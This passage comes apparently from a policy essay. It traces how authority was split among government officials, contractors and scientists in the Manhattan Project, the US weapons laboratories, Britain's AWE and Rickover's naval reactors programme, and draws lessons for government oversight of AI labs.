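The army wanted Du Pont, the chemical company, to build and run the reactors that would make plutonium, one of the two bomb materials. Du Pont could refuse, which gave it some influence over the terms. Late in 1942 it agreed to work for its costs plus a fee of one dollar and gave up any patents, but it wanted the government to bear the risks. In his report, Bush asked the president to authorise contracts that covered companies against any claim arising from the work. The report mentions a very slight chance of an accident destroying all life over a large area "of unknown size".

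By Groves's later account, Du Pont's directors found the papers on the arrangement face down on the table, were told they could read them, and all voted to approve it without turning them over. They had the formal right to refuse, but presumably they trusted the company's president and didn't want to hold up the war effort.

Du Pont's managers and engineers had much more influence than its directors. In November 1942, Groves's project appointed a committee to review the whole programme from a manufacturer's point of view, and three of the committee's four active members worked for Du Pont. The committee recommended giving the operating companies "full responsibility and corresponding authority for progress of the work".

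Du Pont used that authority to overrule the physicists who had invented the reactor. Physicists at the Metallurgical Laboratory, the project's branch at the University of Chicago, thought about 1,500 fuel channels would be enough. Du Pont's engineers insisted on 2,004, and some of the physicists complained about the delay. In September 1944 the first large reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, stopped soon after it started, because one of the products of fission was absorbing neutrons. It could reach full power only because of the extra channels. Du Pont had added them as a general margin for error, as chemical engineers do, without foreseeing this particular problem, and Groves had allowed it.

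The University of California had far less say, although it was the prime contractor for Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. The laboratory's official history, *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), describes the university as virtually unrepresented in policy matters there. Security rules kept its officers out of discussions on technical and administrative policy and left them a narrow range of legal and contractual business. Even the university's name stayed secret until September 1945. A contractor can evidently handle the money and sign the contracts yet have almost no authority.

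### Secrecy and the plan to put scientists in uniform

Groves compartmentalised the project, giving each person only the secret information their task required. The scientists who were to staff Los Alamos opposed this, because many had seen it obstruct other war research. The army agreed to let them talk freely inside the laboratory, and in return the laboratory would be on an isolated mesa behind two fences, with severe restrictions on outside contact.

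The agreement also made Oppenheimer, instead of an army officer, responsible for security policy inside the laboratory. Hawkins and colleagues call this a guarantee that the military would not control what scientists told each other. Oppenheimer and the post's army commander both reported directly to Groves, so neither could give the other orders. Most of the post's officers didn't know what the laboratory was making.

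Compartmentalisation applied in full between sites. Under the rules of June 1943, named representatives of Los Alamos and Chicago could exchange chemical, metallurgical and some nuclear data. They could not discuss the design of weapons or production reactors, or whether large amounts of bomb material would be available when Los Alamos needed them. The estimates Los Alamos received were so vague and contradictory that its leaders said they could not draw up a schedule. They asked for a permanent representative at Oak Ridge, where the project was separating uranium, and in November they got permission for Oppenheimer to visit.

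These rules protected secrets and also gave Groves more power. Anyone who wanted to know how the parts of the project fitted together had to ask his office, so the laboratory heads could not easily compare notes and confront him as a group.

The army originally planned to take fuller control of Los Alamos. Groves and Conant wrote in a February 1943 letter that it would start as a civilian laboratory but come under military rule once the dangerous work of assembling bombs began, when its scientists could become officers. The plan lapsed. Hawkins, who wrote the official history's wartime volume, says it proved unnecessary because the difficulties people had expected from a civilian laboratory didn't appear.

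That is probably only part of the reason. Oppenheimer was willing to become an officer, but two physicists he badly wanted, Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, objected. They came from the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which developed radar as a civilian organisation. Bacher accepted his post on the condition that his letter of acceptance would count as his resignation on the day the laboratory became military. Rabi never joined the staff, though he advised it. Hawkins had been one of Oppenheimer's administrators and wrote for the army in 1946, so he had reasons to stress harmony. He admits in his preface that an official record has to leave out many personal factors.

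Senior physicists could threaten to go back to radar work in 1943, but junior scientists had no such bargaining power. Their average age was under thirty, so most were liable to the draft, and a 21-year-old who left could expect to end up in the infantry. From February 1944 the War Department stopped deferring men under 22, so the army conscripted some of the laboratory's staff and sent them back as soldiers in a Special Engineer Detachment. They did research under civilian group leaders but depended on a military commander for promotion, and they could not bring their wives to live nearby.

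The other restrictions applied to everyone. Until the autumn of 1944, staff could not travel beyond the local area or meet friends from outside except on laboratory business or in a personal emergency. After a rumour spread that the army was secretly censoring mail, Groves's investigation found no evidence of it. Many of the staff then asked for official censorship, which the army began in December 1943.

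Clearances gave Groves power even over Oppenheimer. Army security officers didn't want to clear Oppenheimer because of his past links with Communists, but in July 1943 Groves ordered them to do so without delay. Oppenheimer's position therefore depended on Groves's opinion of him. He lost his clearance after a hearing in 1954.

### How Los Alamos governed itself

Inside the laboratory, the scientists ran most things themselves. A Governing Board of division leaders, senior administrators and people with important liaison jobs shared responsibility with the director. It set requirements for the bomb's parts, reviewed progress and ruled on administrative matters as small as a request for one pickup truck. In its first eight months, it spent about two-thirds of its time on housing, transport, salaries and similar matters.

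A Coordinating Council of group leaders met mainly to exchange information. A weekly colloquium was open to everyone with a scientific degree or equivalent training, and those who attended regularly could learn nearly everything about the laboratory's progress. Hawkins and colleagues concede that the colloquium was hard to justify on narrow technical grounds and was the greatest risk to military security. The laboratory kept it to maintain a sense of shared responsibility, and withholding essential information would have defeated that purpose.

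The army interfered more in pay than in physics. The contracting officer, Lieutenant Colonel S. L. Stewart, had to approve salaries, but he was in Los Angeles and knew the laboratory's problems only in outline. The personnel director proposed a pay scale in June 1943, and the laboratory had no system for promotions until it was approved the following February. His successor, C. D. Shane, took the job in 1944 on the understanding that Stewart would stop vetoing individual decisions except on grounds of federal policy. The dispute resumed a year later, and Shane resigned when the war ended.

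Stewart's veto resembles the earlier case of officials who know little and block a lot. But he could form an opinion on whether a salary was too high, while few officers could have done so about bomb physics. Officials who help run an AI lab might likewise intervene most in pay, hiring and buildings, and leave the most important technical decisions to the lab's managers.

In the summer of 1944 the laboratory found that plutonium from the reactors gave off too many stray neutrons for the gun-type bomb it had planned, which would fire one piece of plutonium into another. The alternative was implosion, using explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides, but nobody yet knew how to do it. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around the problem in August. He also replaced the overloaded Governing Board with an administrative board and a technical board, both of which only advised him.

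Formal authority therefore moved from a board to the director because of a technical failure and a deadline, not an order from the army. The technical board soon stopped meeting because specialised committees had taken over its work. From March 1945 the Cowpuncher Committee directed the implosion programme. Its members were four scientists, a navy captain and the chief engineer of the United Fruit Company. The director still relied on people who understood explosives better than he did.

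### The objections of 1945

Makhijani recounts that the Military Policy Committee discussed where to use the first bomb as early as May 1943. Scientists made their main attempts to influence that decision two years later.

James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate at the Metallurgical Laboratory, had joined the project on the condition that he could put his views to someone at the highest level before the United States used a bomb. In June 1945 he chaired the committee of seven that wrote the Franck Report. The report argued that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and ruin the chances of international control, and it proposed demonstrating the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island. Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June but didn't get to see Stimson. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, left it with Stimson's office and added a note pointing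 out that the report left out the lives the bomb might save.

Stimson already had the Interim Committee to advise him on such questions. On 1 June it had recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning. Its scientific panel consisted of Oppenheimer, Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. On 16 June the panel replied that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. The Interim Committee then confirmed its recommendation. One member, the navy under secretary Ralph Bard, changed his mind and unsuccessfully asked that Japan be warned.

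The panel gave scientists a formal voice, but the government chose its four members, all of whom held senior posts in the project. They also knew less about this question than their superiors did, although scientists usually know things their superiors don't. Oppenheimer said years later that they had known next to nothing about the military situation in Japan.

Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, tried to reach the president directly. His petition of 17 July 1945 asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail, and to weigh the moral responsibility even then. It carried 70 signatures, including his own. Szilard gave it to Compton, who sent it to Groves's deputy, who passed it to Groves. Groves kept it until 1 August, five days before the attack on Hiroshima, when he sent it to Stimson's office.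 Truman was in Europe, and there is no sign that he saw it. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer had discouraged people from circulating an earlier version.

The signatures don't show what most of the scientists wanted. A poll of 150 people at the Chicago laboratory that July found that 46% favoured a military demonstration in Japan before full use of the weapon, though that wording was ambiguous. Another 26% preferred a demonstration in the United States. Only 15% chose using the bomb in whatever way the military thought most effective.

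Unlike OpenAI's staff in 2023, the Chicago scientists had little leverage, because by July 1945 their laboratory had finished most of its work for the bomb. This gave them time to think about the consequences, but it also meant Groves would have lost little if they had all resigned. He still needed the staff of Los Alamos, who were working long hours to meet his deadline and mostly didn't object. Bacher had succeeded in 1943 because he made his demand before he started work.

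### What Congress knew

Congress paid for the project knowing very little about it. In a December 1942 report, Bush estimated the total cost at about $400 million, of which the army had $85 million. He asked for permission to sign contracts for more than the available funds and get the money from Congress afterwards. The final cost was about $2 billion, most of it hidden in general military appropriations.

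Stimson, Marshall and Bush briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives in February 1944 and four senators that June. Five members of the House Appropriations Committee visited Oak Ridge in May 1945. Truman, as a senator investigating waste in war production, asked about the project in 1943 but dropped the matter at Stimson's request. He got a full briefing only on 25 April 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president. Wallace, his predecessor as vice president, had belonged to the Top Policy Group, so access depended on whom Roosevelt chose to tell rather than on the office they held.

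### What came from government and what came from war

An AI lab would start from a much stronger position than Los Alamos did. The government created Los Alamos and required scientists on government research contracts to assign their inventions to the United States. Du Pont's shareholders had no claim on the bomb. OpenAI and Anthropic already own their models, employ the people who made them and earn money from customers other than the government.

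The Metallurgical Laboratory may be a better guide than Los Alamos to what would happen to an AI lab inside a merged government project. It had the essential knowledge before the army arrived, but it lost control of the engineering to a company that Groves trusted more. Its staff lost influence once they had handed over what they knew.

MIT's radar laboratory helps to separate the effects of government from those of war. It operated during the same war, also under a university contract and with government money, but it reported to Bush's civilian agency. Its staff kept more of their freedom to exchange information, and no general could give its director orders. Groves's chain of command and strict compartmentalisation therefore came from the choice of the army as manager and the exceptional secrecy of the bomb, since neither war alone nor government funding required them. American physicists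 had already accepted some secrecy in 1940, when they agreed among themselves to hold back papers on fission.

Because of government involvement, the state owned the inventions and was their only customer, which could happen again in peacetime. The war did more to make the scientists easy to control. It gave the army the power to draft people, made resignation look like desertion, and made the military budget large enough to hide $2 billion in. It also gave Groves a reason to hurry, which left little time for anyone to question him.

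But the emergency rested partly on a mistaken belief. *Manhattan*, the army's official history (Jones, 1985), describes "what was believed to be a desperate race with Germany". The German programme had foundered by mid-1942, and the Americans had little reliable intelligence about it until late in the war, according to the notes to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. A government that believed it was in a similar race over AI could create much of the same pressure without a war.

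The pressure did not ease when the belief in a German bomb proved wrong. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had no bomb. In a memoir excerpted by the Nuclear Museum, he writes that he had felt a "disagreeable shock" in March 1944 when Groves said that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project on grounds of conscience. The others stayed, and they worked faster after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

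## The nuclear weapons laboratories since 1946: government owner, outside operator

In the autumn of 1945, the War Department wanted a commission for atomic energy on which military officers could serve. Scientists from the wartime laboratories, including physicists who had failed to get a petition to President Truman that summer, successfully lobbied Congress against it. Congress passed a rival bill by Senator Brien McMahon, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. Ever since, the government has owned the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons and paid universities or companies to run them. This arrangement provides eighty years of evidence on how officials and outside managers divide power over the same laboratory.

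### Five commissioners, their advisers and the president

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the U.S. Congress made a new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the owner of all bomb material and of any plant that could make enough of it for a weapon. Three committees watched or advised the commission.

| Body | Members | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission | Five people whom the president chose and the Senate confirmed | Run the programme by majority vote |
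| General Advisory Committee | Nine civilians whom the president chose | Advise on science and technology |
| Military Liaison Committee | Representatives of the War and Navy departments | See everything that concerned weapons, and take a dispute through either department's secretary to the president |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | Nine senators and nine representatives | Question the commission, which had to keep it informed, and draft laws |

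Commissioners could hold no other job, which ruled out serving military officers. Each had a power share of 0.2, so the sum of squares was 0.20, lower than in any of the earlier examples of a single co-run lab. The president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. That wording may protect commissioners less than it appears to, since members of today's Nuclear Regulatory Commission have the same protection and Trump dismissed one in June 2025 without giving a cause.

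The advisers had no vote, and the president had the last word on weapons. He decided each year how much bomb material to produce, and his decision was final in any dispute a service secretary brought to him. He also appointed the commission's general manager, so the commissioners were like a board that can't choose its own chief executive.

### How a contractor-operated laboratory works

Los Alamos kept its wartime operator, the University of California. Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of weapons, became a separate laboratory in 1949. The telephone company AT&T ran it until 1993 without taking a profit.

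The government owns the land, the buildings and the weapon designs. The operator employs the staff and picks the director, whom the government has to approve. To keep the job, a director needs the operator's confidence, the government's approval and a security clearance. When the government changes operators, nearly all the staff stay at the lab under a new employer.

Government officials decide what the laboratories work on. Since 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a partly independent agency inside the Department of Energy, has done this with money from Congress. The Nuclear Weapons Council, which the Department of Defense describes as a place to settle differences between the Pentagon and NNSA, gives guidance on the whole stockpile. By tradition, the government decides what it wants done and the operator decides how to do it.

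NNSA also steers the labs through the operator's fee. It sets goals at the start of the year and grades the operator at the end, and part of the fee depends on the grade. Under some contracts, good grades have also earned the operator extra years running the lab. These incentives affect the operator's owners and senior managers much more than the physicists, most of whom get the same salary whatever the grade.

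### The hydrogen bomb

The first serious test of the 1946 arrangement came after the Soviet Union exploded an atomic bomb in August 1949. Edward Teller, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos during the war, wanted an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful. So did Ernest Lawrence, who ran the University of California's Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, and Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners.

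The General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, met at the end of October. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Six thought the United States should never build one, while Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted Washington to seek an international pledge against it first. The members objected on moral grounds and also doubted that Teller's design would work. Three of the five commissioners broadly agreed.

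Truman then asked the secretaries of state and defence and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, for a recommendation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the bomb, and McMahon, who by then chaired the Joint Committee, pressed the president hard. On 31 January 1950 Truman met his three advisers for about seven minutes, heard Lilienthal's reservations and approved the work.

A committee that included several of the country's best physicists had therefore lost, and so had a majority of the commission. Truman knew little about bomb physics, but unlike the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, he could turn to other experts. Teller and Lawrence were as eminent as most of the committee and disagreed with it. An adviser without a vote has the most influence when nobody else is competent to give advice, and the committee was no longer in that position by the time it met.

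Los Alamos had no workable design when Truman gave his order, though. Calculations during 1950 by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others showed that Teller's scheme would probably fail, as the committee had suspected. Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found a different approach, and Los Alamos tested it successfully on 1 November 1952. Oppenheimer stopped objecting once he saw the new idea, which he later called "technically sweet". Truman could order the attempt, but he couldn't control how long it would take or whether it would work. Officials who ordered an AI lab to train a more capable model would be in the same position if the lab didn't yet know how.

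### Livermore as a rival

Teller thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly. He left in 1951 and campaigned for a second weapons laboratory. The General Advisory Committee objected that it would divide too few experts between two places, but Teller had allies in the Joint Committee and the air force, which considered paying for a laboratory of its own. The commission gave in, and Livermore opened in California in September 1952 under Herbert York, a 30-year-old physicist. Its first two test devices, in the spring of 1953, released far less energy than planned, but the laboratory went on to design many of the country's warheads.

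The University of California ran both laboratories for the same government owner, so the rivalry was between two directors and their staffs. It still helped officials, who could now ask one group of bomb designers to examine another's claims. In the earlier example, officials could judge 20% of a lab's proposals, and the managers got their way 72% of the time. If a rival lab honestly assesses half the proposals the officials couldn't judge, they are informed about 60% of all proposals, and the managers get their way 36% of the time.

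If the frontier labs were merged into a single project, a government could preserve some of the benefit of competition by keeping two teams with separate directors. Staff would also have a second place to work. But the benefit depends on the two teams wanting different things. If both want a bigger budget or fewer limits on training, officials will get the same answer from each and the figure will stay near 72%.

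Livermore's founding also showed that scientists could get around their superiors. Teller had lost the argument with the managers of Los Alamos and the advisory committee, but he won by finding support elsewhere in the government. Outside allies can check a laboratory's leaders, but in this case they also helped one determined scientist defeat most of his colleagues.

### Oppenheimer's clearance

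By late 1953 Oppenheimer had left the advisory committee and was only a consultant to the commission, which Strauss now chaired. A former staff director of the Joint Committee wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets, and the commission suspended his clearance.

Oppenheimer asked for a hearing, which took place in April and May 1954. Most of the allegations concerned his ties to Communist friends and relatives before and during the war, which Groves had known about when he cleared Oppenheimer in 1943. Another was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. The FBI tapped his telephone and passed reports of his talks with his lawyers to Strauss. The three-man panel found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commissioners upheld that decision four to one on 29 June,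 a day before his contract was due to expire. Henry Smyth, the only physicist among them, dissented.

The facts about Oppenheimer hadn't changed since 1943, but the government no longer needed him. His removal did the weapons programme little harm in the short run. Hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos signed a protest but kept working. OpenAI's staff could threaten to move to Microsoft in 2023, whereas a bomb designer who left Los Alamos could lawfully design bombs only at Livermore.

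The government also had power over laboratory directors through its control of security clearances. It could not order the University of California to dismiss a director the way a company's board dismisses a chief executive, but a director without a clearance could not have done the job. If an AI lab's work became mostly secret, officials would gain a similar power over its chief executive, and the board could not reverse their decision.

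Formal safeguards did little for Oppenheimer. He had a hearing, lawyers and a written decision, but Lewis Strauss, who wanted him gone, chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, which revoked his clearance. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer died, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision because the commission had broken its own rules. It is hard to tell how many later advisers kept quiet because of what happened to him, since nobody records withheld advice.

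### Company-led operators and larger fees

Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. The Joint Committee lasted until 1977, according to Stanford University Libraries' *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*. That same year, the laboratories came under the new Department of Energy. A single secretary then held the authority that five commissioners had shared, and several congressional committees divided the work of the specialised Joint Committee.

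The University of California ran Los Alamos for six decades without having to compete for the contract. Its fee was small, about $8 million a year towards the end. The laboratory dealt with a suspected spy in 1999, and later with missing computer equipment and an investigation into purchasing fraud. In 2004 the director stopped nearly all work because two secret disks seemed to be missing, but investigators concluded that the disks had never existed.

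The Department of Energy put the contract out to tender. In June 2006 Los Alamos passed to a company in which the university was a partner with the engineering firm Bechtel and two other contractors. A similar company took over Livermore in October 2007. The maximum fee at Los Alamos rose to more than $70 million, which gave officials much more financial leverage over the operator.

In February 2014, a drum of radioactive waste that Los Alamos had packed with the wrong kind of cat litter burst in an underground store, which then closed for almost three years. The National Nuclear Security Administration responded by paying the laboratory's operator only about $6 million for the year, out of a possible $63 million or so, and taking back an extra contract year that it had already awarded. Even the full fee was only about 3% of the laboratory's $2 billion budget, and the director stayed until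 he retired at the end of 2017. A year later, a nonprofit partnership of the University of California, Texas A&M University and the research organisation Battelle took over as operator. A physicist who worked at Los Alamos from 2000 to 2020 could have kept the same job under three employers.

A threat to an operator's fee can make its managers more careful about whatever officials grade. The threat did not prevent the accident, presumably because officials had not thought to grade the choice of cat litter. The larger fee also gave companies more reason to keep these contracts. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a campaign group, points to a 2014 inspector general's inquiry into Sandia, which Lockheed Martin ran at the time. The inspector general found that Sandia had spent federal money lobbying to extend its own contract. Sandia paid the government about $4.8 million in a settlement the next year.

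### The Augustine–Mies panel

Congress created NNSA after the spying scare to give the weapons laboratories one clear chain of command. Under the U.S. Code, an operator's employees take no orders from anyone in the Department of Energy outside NNSA, except the secretary. But other offices in the department kept sending them requirements.

In 2013 Congress asked a panel to find out what had gone wrong. Its leaders were Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had commanded the country's nuclear forces. Schneider and Jacobson (2014), in *Governance Panel to Congress*, report that Augustine told a House subcommittee that the "NNSA experiment" had failed, and that Mies called the agency's model "fundamentally flawed". In their *Interim Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel on the Governance of the Nuclear Security Enterprise*,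 Augustine and Mies stressed that they had no doubts about the weapons themselves.

The final report, in November 2014, said the partnership had become a distant and sometimes hostile relationship between customer and contractor. Many officials could delay work or add a requirement, but few were responsible for the result. The panel wanted to end NNSA's partial independence and put a strong secretary in charge, with a director of nuclear security who would serve for at least six years. It also wanted fixed fees in place of the yearly grading. It admired the naval reactors programme that Admiral Hyman Rickover had built, where officials stayed for years and knew the engineering. Mies (2016), in *Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel on the Governance of the Nuclear Security Enterprise*, counted 19 major recommendations in five areas.

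Aghion and Tirole's model helps explain how close supervision can leave officials with so little control. Officials who check travel, purchases and forms intervene often but don't learn which projects are good, and their interference discourages managers from taking initiative or volunteering information.

Augustine's background is a reason for some caution, since he had led the company that ran Sandia and contractors generally favor less supervision. But other reviewers without that history reached similar conclusions. The National Research Council's *Aligning the Governance Structure of the NNSA Laboratories to Meet 21st Century National Security Challenges* (2015) considered whether other agencies that use the laboratories should share in governing them. It advised against shared governance because each additional agency would bring its own overseers and congressional committees.

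Two years later, the National Academies' *Report 1 on Tracking and Assessing Governance and Management Reform in the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2017) recommended that NNSA develop a proper plan for reform and a way to measure progress. The last report in the series, in 2020, found that relations with the operators had improved but that there were still too many burdensome procedures. Congress never adopted the panel's main proposal, and NNSA remains partly independent.

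### A report that officials may not change

In one respect the law protects the laboratories' knowledge from the officials above them. President Clinton introduced a yearly assessment of the stockpile in 1995, after the United States had stopped explosive tests, and Congress later made it compulsory. The statute moved in 2025 from Title 50 of the U.S. Code to section 6117 of Title 10, the text of which appears in PolicyRisk's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress Regarding the Condition*. It works as follows:

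1. The heads of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia and the commander of the country's nuclear forces each assess the weapons they are responsible for. A team with experts from the other two laboratories challenges each laboratory's work.
2. By 1 December they report to the secretary of energy or defence. They have to say whether an underground test is necessary and list anything that makes it hard for them to judge.
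3. By 1 February the two secretaries send the reports to the president "without change". They may add comments.
4. By 15 March the president forwards everything to Congress. If he doesn't, the directors and the commander have to brief the defence committees themselves by 30 March.

The annual assessment at Los Alamos takes about 14 months and more than 1,000 people, according to the laboratory's *Foundation of stockpile confidence*, so work on each year's report starts before the previous year's is finished.

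This means a secretary who dislikes a finding can argue with it but can't soften it, and a president can't keep it from Congress by failing to pass it on. The directors still have no veto. An equivalent law for AI would require a lab's head of safety to report on each model once a year to the regulator and the full board, and would let the chief executive comment on the report but not edit it.

The arrangement has weaknesses. Each challenge team reports to the director whose work it has challenged, and the director then summarises its findings for Washington. The director also works for an operator whose fee the government controls. Up to at least 2024, officials said that the assessments had found no need for a nuclear test. That may be correct, but the reports are secret, so scientists outside the system can't check it.

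### Britain's return to direct ownership

Britain tried the contractor-operated model and gave it up. The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) makes the country's warheads at Aldermaston and Burghfield. Wallace (2020), then the defence secretary, told Parliament that a private company first ran AWE under contract in 1993, and that a second, AWE Management, won a 25-year contract in 1999. Lockheed Martin owned 51% of AWE Management, and the service company Serco and the engineering firm Jacobs owned 24.5% each. The Ministry of Defence kept ownership of the sites and, according to Newbury Today's *Ministry of Defence to manage AWE in government renationalisation*, a golden share that let it outvote the other shareholders.

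Despite those rights, the ministry was slow to learn what was happening at the sites. The National Audit Office's *Managing infrastructure projects on nuclear-regulated sites* (2020) examined a new warhead assembly plant at Burghfield. Problems began soon after the ministry approved AWE's projects in 2011, but officials didn't notice the poor progress until late 2013 and understood its scale only in 2015.

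When the ministry postponed work to save money in the current year, the contract counted the postponed spending as a saving and AWE received a share of it, while the ministry kept paying management fees. These terms, which lasted until 2016, contributed to a £97 million rise in costs. The ministry sent AWE two formal warnings, but it couldn't credibly threaten to end the contract because it needed the site to keep operating.

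The ministry said in 2019 that it was considering alternatives, and it took over the operating company on 1 July 2021. Wallace said the old arrangement had brought stability. Civil Service World's *Government brings nuclear warheads in house to enable investment in technology* quotes him as ending it to simplify the relationship with AWE and gain more freedom to invest. The ministry now appoints AWE's board.

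*No Go for GOCO* (government-owned, contractor-operated), a paper by two analysts at the defence think tank RUSI, doubted that ownership would be enough. The ministry had lost so much of its own nuclear expertise that it relied on staff on loan from AWE, some of whom helped it judge AWE's work. The same audit supports this doubt. Two other projects, at sites that belonged to Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems, also ran late and over budget, so the trouble didn't depend on who owned the sites.

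Results since 2021 are mixed. AWE reports that Aldermaston has returned to routine attention from the nuclear safety regulator, which had inspected it more closely than most sites for over a decade. But the National Audit Office's *Spending watchdog issues qualified opinions on Ministry of Defence accounts* found that in 2024–25 the ministry couldn't produce evidence for the value of £1.5 billion of older AWE projects. Some of that is presumably a legacy of the contractors, but the ministry had by then been sole owner for nearly four years.

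### How much the laboratories decided

The National Nuclear Security Administration's roughly 2,000 federal employees oversee more than 50,000 people who work for the operators. Laboratory directors also tended to stay in their jobs longer than the officials who oversaw them. Norris Bradbury, who succeeded Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, ran it from 1945 to 1970, under five presidents and five chairmen of the Atomic Energy Commission. Officials rarely knew enough about weapons design to propose an alternative, so in practice the laboratories kept most of the authority over it.

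The laboratories also influenced decisions that clearly belonged to the president. In 1978 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, Harold Agnew and Roger Batzel, told President Carter that he couldn't rely on the weapons if he agreed to a complete ban on tests. Agnew later claimed that they had changed Carter's mind. The Joint Chiefs and the energy secretary also opposed the ban, so Agnew may have taken too much credit. The rivalry between the laboratories didn't help Carter, because both wanted to keep testing. He got the opposite advice from Bradbury, by then retired, and two other weapons experts, who wrote that careful maintenance could keep the weapons reliable without tests.

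In 1995 the directors told Clinton that they could manage without tests if they had enough money for computer simulation and new experimental machines. That August he endorsed a complete test ban and promised them the programme. He wanted the treaty and had good reason to pay for the directors' support, since senators would ask them whether the weapons still worked.

Within the laboratories, the directors held most of this influence. The University of California's regents formally employed them, but few regents knew the secret work well enough to question it. In 1990 most of the university's faculty who voted on the matter wanted it to stop running the laboratories, but the regents renewed the contracts. Staff could object, as they did over Oppenheimer, but they had almost nowhere else to do the same work. Only the director dealt regularly with the secretary, the generals and Congress, none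 of whom could easily check his claims without asking another weapons designer.

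## Naval reactors and Polaris: programme heads who gained power from two masters

For 33 years, Hyman Rickover ran the naval reactors programme, which the Augustine–Mies panel admired. He answered to two agencies, the navy and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), yet he had more freedom than any director of a weapons laboratory. His career suggests that a second supervisor does not necessarily mean more supervision. An AI lab's chief executive who took on a government partner would also have two supervisors, the board and the state.

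### Two posts in one office

A nuclear submarine needed both the AEC, which by law developed reactors, and the navy, which designed, built and operated ships. Rickover, then a navy captain, had studied reactors at Oak Ridge from 1946 and pressed both agencies to start the project. In August 1948, at his urging, the navy set up a nuclear power branch in its Bureau of Ships and put him in charge. The AEC soon created a division of reactor development, and early in 1949 he took over the division's naval reactors branch as well.

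Rickover had one staff for both jobs. Duncan (1990), in *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy*, writes that outsiders could not easily tell which of the 126 people in Rickover's Washington office in 1957 worked for which agency.

*Nuclear Navy* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1974), the official history of the programme's early years, explains what Rickover gained from holding posts in both the navy and the AEC. Neither agency could easily keep information from him or act without his knowledge. He could speak for the navy at the AEC and for the AEC at the navy, which let him avoid some of the red tape in each. He could also assemble more people and money than either agency alone would have given him.

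When neither agency would act, Rickover could start things himself. He might draft a request to the navy for Lawrence Hafstad, his superior at the AEC, to sign, and then draft the navy's approval for Admiral Earle Mills, who ran the Bureau of Ships. Hafstad and Mills still had to sign, and Hewlett and Duncan say it often took weeks to persuade them, so the Nuclear Museum makes the process sound too easy when it describes Rickover as sending letters to himself. He did decide what the two men were asked to approve, though they kept their formal authority.

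Rickover could also use one agency's wishes to move the other. The defence think tank CSBA recounts that he drafted a formal requirement for a nuclear submarine, which the navy's top admiral signed in August 1949. That October Walter Zinn, who ran the AEC's Argonne laboratory near Chicago, agreed to put the submarine reactor ahead of his other reactor projects, but only because he understood that the navy considered it vital. He told Hafstad that he had never heard a qualified military expert explain why. The AEC was therefore deferring to a navy judgement that Rickover himself had put in writing.

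Rickover's superiors also kept leaving. Between 1947 and 1962 there were seven secretaries of defence, nine navy secretaries and five AEC chairmen, and he outlasted most of them. A new superior who wanted to understand the programme had to learn it from people who had run it for a decade. Hewlett and Duncan think the AEC was usually relieved to have one less programme to worry about.

### How Congress kept him in office

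The navy tried to retire Rickover early. Its selection boards passed him over for promotion in 1951 and 1952, and under its rules he would have had to leave in 1953. The Senate could not vote on an officer the navy had not nominated, but it had to confirm the other promotions, so it held up the navy's entire list of new admirals. The navy secretary then convened a special board, which chose Rickover for promotion.

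Congress secured Rickover's next promotion in 1958 and stopped the navy from retiring him at the normal age in 1964. After that he needed reappointment every two years, and he got it for 18 years. In 1973 Congress made him a full admiral.

He had this support mainly because his submarines worked. The first, the *Nautilus*, went to sea in January 1955. He also courted legislators. He was far more polite to them than to admirals or company presidents, and he told them about failures as well as successes. For example, he admitted that the sodium-cooled reactor in his second submarine had been a mistake.

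Congress was in effect a third master, and it knew much less about reactors than the other two. It could judge whether a submarine ran, but it relied on Rickover for almost everything else. He resembled the informed subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model, whose superior trusts him, except that Congress could also overrule his other bosses.

In 1981 the navy secretary, John Lehman, announced that he would not reappoint Rickover, who was about to turn 82. The navy and the Department of Energy, which had taken over the AEC's part of the programme, agreed on a successor, and this time Congress did not save Rickover. His age was a good argument against him, but he had also lost his most dependable ally in 1977, when Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

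### Westinghouse, General Electric and the man at Bettis

Westinghouse, at the Bettis laboratory near Pittsburgh, and General Electric, at the Knolls laboratory in New York State, did most of the reactor design. The AEC owned both laboratories. Rickover called himself the companies' customer but behaved more like their manager.

The Westinghouse contract of July 1949 helped Rickover because it was vague. Nobody yet knew what the work would involve, so the two sides promised to proceed "in a spirit of partnership and friendly cooperation" and agreed on a fixed fee of $121,570 for the first year. They left the details for later, so whoever gave the daily instructions would settle them.

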